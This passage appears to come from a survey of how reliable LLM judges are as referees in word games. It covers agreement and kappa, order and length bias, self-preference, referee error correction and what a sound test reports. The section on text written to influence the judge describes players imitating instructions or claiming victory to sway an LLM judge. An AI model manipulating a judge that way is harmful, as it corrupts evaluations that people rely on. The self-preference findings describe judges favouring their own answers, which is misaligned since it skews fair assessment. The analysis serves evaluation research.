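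These models are now old. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released up to March 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts on three standard tests.

| Test | What the human labels record | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer experts preferred | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
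| RewardBench | Which answer of a pair is the better one | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

The best judges were very good at identifying correct answers but much worse at matching experts' preferences. Judging an argument or a witty exchange is more like the preference task. A judge's rank on one test also poorly predicted its rank on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench.

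Norman and colleagues emphasise the gap between raw agreement of about 85% on MT-Bench and a kappa of about 0.48, and attribute it to agreement by chance. But by their own formula, with the chance agreement of one third that they give, 85% raw agreement would produce a kappa of 0.78. Ties are a more likely explanation, because the raw figures leave out pairs that the experts considered equal, while kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 would then mean that the judges matched the experts on about 65% of all pairs. If so, LLM judges do well when people have a clear preference but often pick a winner where people see a draw. In a five-round game, a couple of such rounds could decide the result.

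### Order and length

Many LLM judges change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges, and the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o-mini changed 38%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rates for three smaller models ranged from 25% to 76%. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, the effect is strongest when the answers are close in quality, so the order matters most in close games.

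The same judge can favour the first answer in one test and the second in another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of text summaries, 329 of the same model's verdicts depended on the order. It consistently chose the second summary in 273 of them and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 also strongly favoured the second summary in that test, although Norman and colleagues had found that order had little effect on its verdicts on MT-Bench. A developer therefore can't rely on a published measure of a judge's bias to correct its verdicts in a different test.

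Repeating a test with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal whether the judge prefers one position. Qwen3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time it saw the same pair in the same order, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1. Yet across both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge with no preference.

The usual remedy, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. This works for two separate answers, but reversing the messages in a conversation makes it meaningless if the second speaker is replying to the first. A referee can still swap the players' labels, and the players can play again with the other one going first. Scoring each player separately against a list of criteria doesn't remove the problem. In *Am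 I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the criteria changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the judge with the least bias.

The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. Longer answers had a mild advantage in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), winning 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage when eight models ranked one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. Doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places out of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. In simulated eight-turn consultations, the gain was 2.70 places.

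Some of that gain may be deserved, because completeness was one of the criteria and a longer answer can cover more. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. The effect of length evidently depends on the task and the criteria. A game with a judge should probably cap message length, which is also fairer to a human player who types slowly.

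### Preference for their own answers

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may simply have written good answers. To separate the two, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is 1. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest figure, 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the lowest, 0.32. The preference was very slightly stronger when the models' names were hidden, so the judges were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. In the simulated consultations, the average was lower, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, but still clearly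 above zero.

This measure shows that judges disagree, but not which of them is right. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their comparison with doctors' opinions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the problem by comparing each judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements. Not every judge favours its own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges underrated theirs compared with other judges' scores, with biases ranging from −38% to +90%.

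On IFEval, where verdicts are objectively right or wrong, self-preference was weaker and less certain. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.66, where 1 means no self-preference, but the margin of error ran from 1.10 to 2.35. For most of the twelve judges, the margin included 1.

It isn't known whether the same model plays the character and the referee in War of Words. If it does, these results suggest the character may have an advantage. The comparisons were between models, so it is unclear how large that advantage would be against a person.

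### Text written to influence the judge

When an LLM judges the game, a player can also write messages to sway the judge instead of the opponent. The judge receives its instructions and the players' messages in the same prompt, so a player can imitate an instruction, claim to have won, or sound authoritative. A text search can't be persuaded, but a player can still evade it by respelling a word.

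Bavaresco and colleagues' results suggest how much misleading text can matter. One of their collections has ordinary pairs of answers and adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer is designed to look attractive. GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.84 on the ordinary pairs to 0.58 on the adversarial ones. If chance agreement was 50%, it chose the right answer 92% and 79% of the time, respectively. Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model, fell from 0.54 to 0.06, barely better than chance. The adversarial answers did not try to give the judge orders, so the figures don't measure that kind of attack. Newer judges may also be harder to mislead. Still, awarding prizes or training models based on an LLM judge's verdicts gives players a reason to look for such weaknesses.

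### How referee errors distort a result

Even a fairly accurate referee can report a misleading violation rate when violations are rare. Let θ be the true rate, s the share of violations that the referee catches, and c the share of clean replies that it correctly passes. The rate it reports is then

p = s · θ + (1 − c) · (1 − θ).

Suppose that 5% of replies really contain a violation, and that the referee catches 95% of violations but wrongly flags 3% of clean replies. It will report

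0.95 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0475 + 0.0285 = 0.076,

or 7.6%. The reported rate is half as high again as the true one, and three in every eight flagged replies are clean. Over a whole game the false alarms accumulate. If the errors are independent, a player who never says the word would still have a 46% chance of losing a twenty-reply game.

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

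Here that is 0.046 / 0.92, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the referee is poor. This happens because the denominator gets close to zero. For a referee with s = 0.60 and c = 0.55, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate would shift the corrected rate by nearly seven points.

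Using the same referee for every model can still produce an unfair comparison, because the referee's error rates can differ between models. Suppose chatbot A says the word in 2% of replies but often refuses by quoting the rule, so the referee wrongly flags 6% of its clean replies. Chatbot B says the word in 5% of replies but rarely quotes the rule, so the referee wrongly flags only 1% of its clean replies. If the referee catches 95% of real violations by both, it will report violation rates of 7.8% for A and 5.7% for B, making A look worse even though it says the word less often. Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts from LLM judges could also rank models in the wrong order on Chatbot Arena, and that the correction helped restore the right order.

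To use the correction, researchers need a sample that people have checked, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. In a checked sample, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false-alarm rate was therefore about 3%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If a word-game referee had the same results on a sample of this size, a reported violation rate of 7.6% could consist entirely of false alarms.

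Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

where n is the number of replies the referee scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and violating replies in the checked sample. With 1,000 scored replies and 100 checked examples of each kind, the corrected 5% has a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. When violations are rare, the clean examples matter far more. Lee and colleagues' rule would divide the same 200 examples into about 181 clean and 19 violating, which reduces the margin to 3.2 points.

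Checking 200 random replies by hand and ignoring the referee would give a margin of 3.0 points, so at this scale the referee adds nothing. With a very large number of scored replies, the margin with the referee falls to about 2.6. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough to beat human checking alone on Chatbot Arena, even with unlimited verdicts, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

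In word games, it is often simpler to have a person read every flagged reply. In the example with 1,000 replies, the referee flags about 76, which would take an hour or so to read. Removing the false alarms leaves about 47 or 48 real violations, close to the true 50. The person would then need to check a sample of the unflagged replies for the few that the referee missed.

### What a sound test reports

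The matching rule should be specific enough for someone else to apply, so it should state whether plurals, compounds, translations, spelled-out words and quotations count. Counting exact uses and related forms separately, as Candussio and colleagues do, lets readers apply a looser or stricter standard. The prompt should give the players the same rule the referee applies.

For the human-checked sample, researchers should publish how many replies were clean, how many broke the rules, and how many of each the referee got wrong, separately for each model they compare. If an LLM judge decides who played better, they should also say how they treated ties. Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa, judging each pair in both orders, repeating every verdict at least three times and using at least two different tests. In a game, each player should also take both roles and go first equally often.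 Researchers should report the share of verdicts that changed when the order was reversed.

Researchers should count refusals and invalid games separately. Suppose that in 100 games the defender says the word in 10, refuses to engage in 20, and converses normally without saying it in 60, and the other 10 are invalid. The defender says the word in 10% of all games, but in 14% of the valid games in which it engages. Readers need all four counts to work out these percentages. SPAG's win rates leave out invalid games, and the win rates that Hu and colleagues report don't show how the model won. Chalamalasetti and colleagues count a game as aborted if the clue-giver uses a banned word, although they tell the clue-giver in the prompt that this loses the game.

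The referee can also fail to answer. Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random answer whenever a model refused to judge an item or gave an unusable answer. This let them compare all the models on the same number of items, but it makes a judge that often refuses look like one that often disagrees with people. In a game, a random verdict could give a round to the wrong player, so it would be better to record no decision and have a person settle the round.
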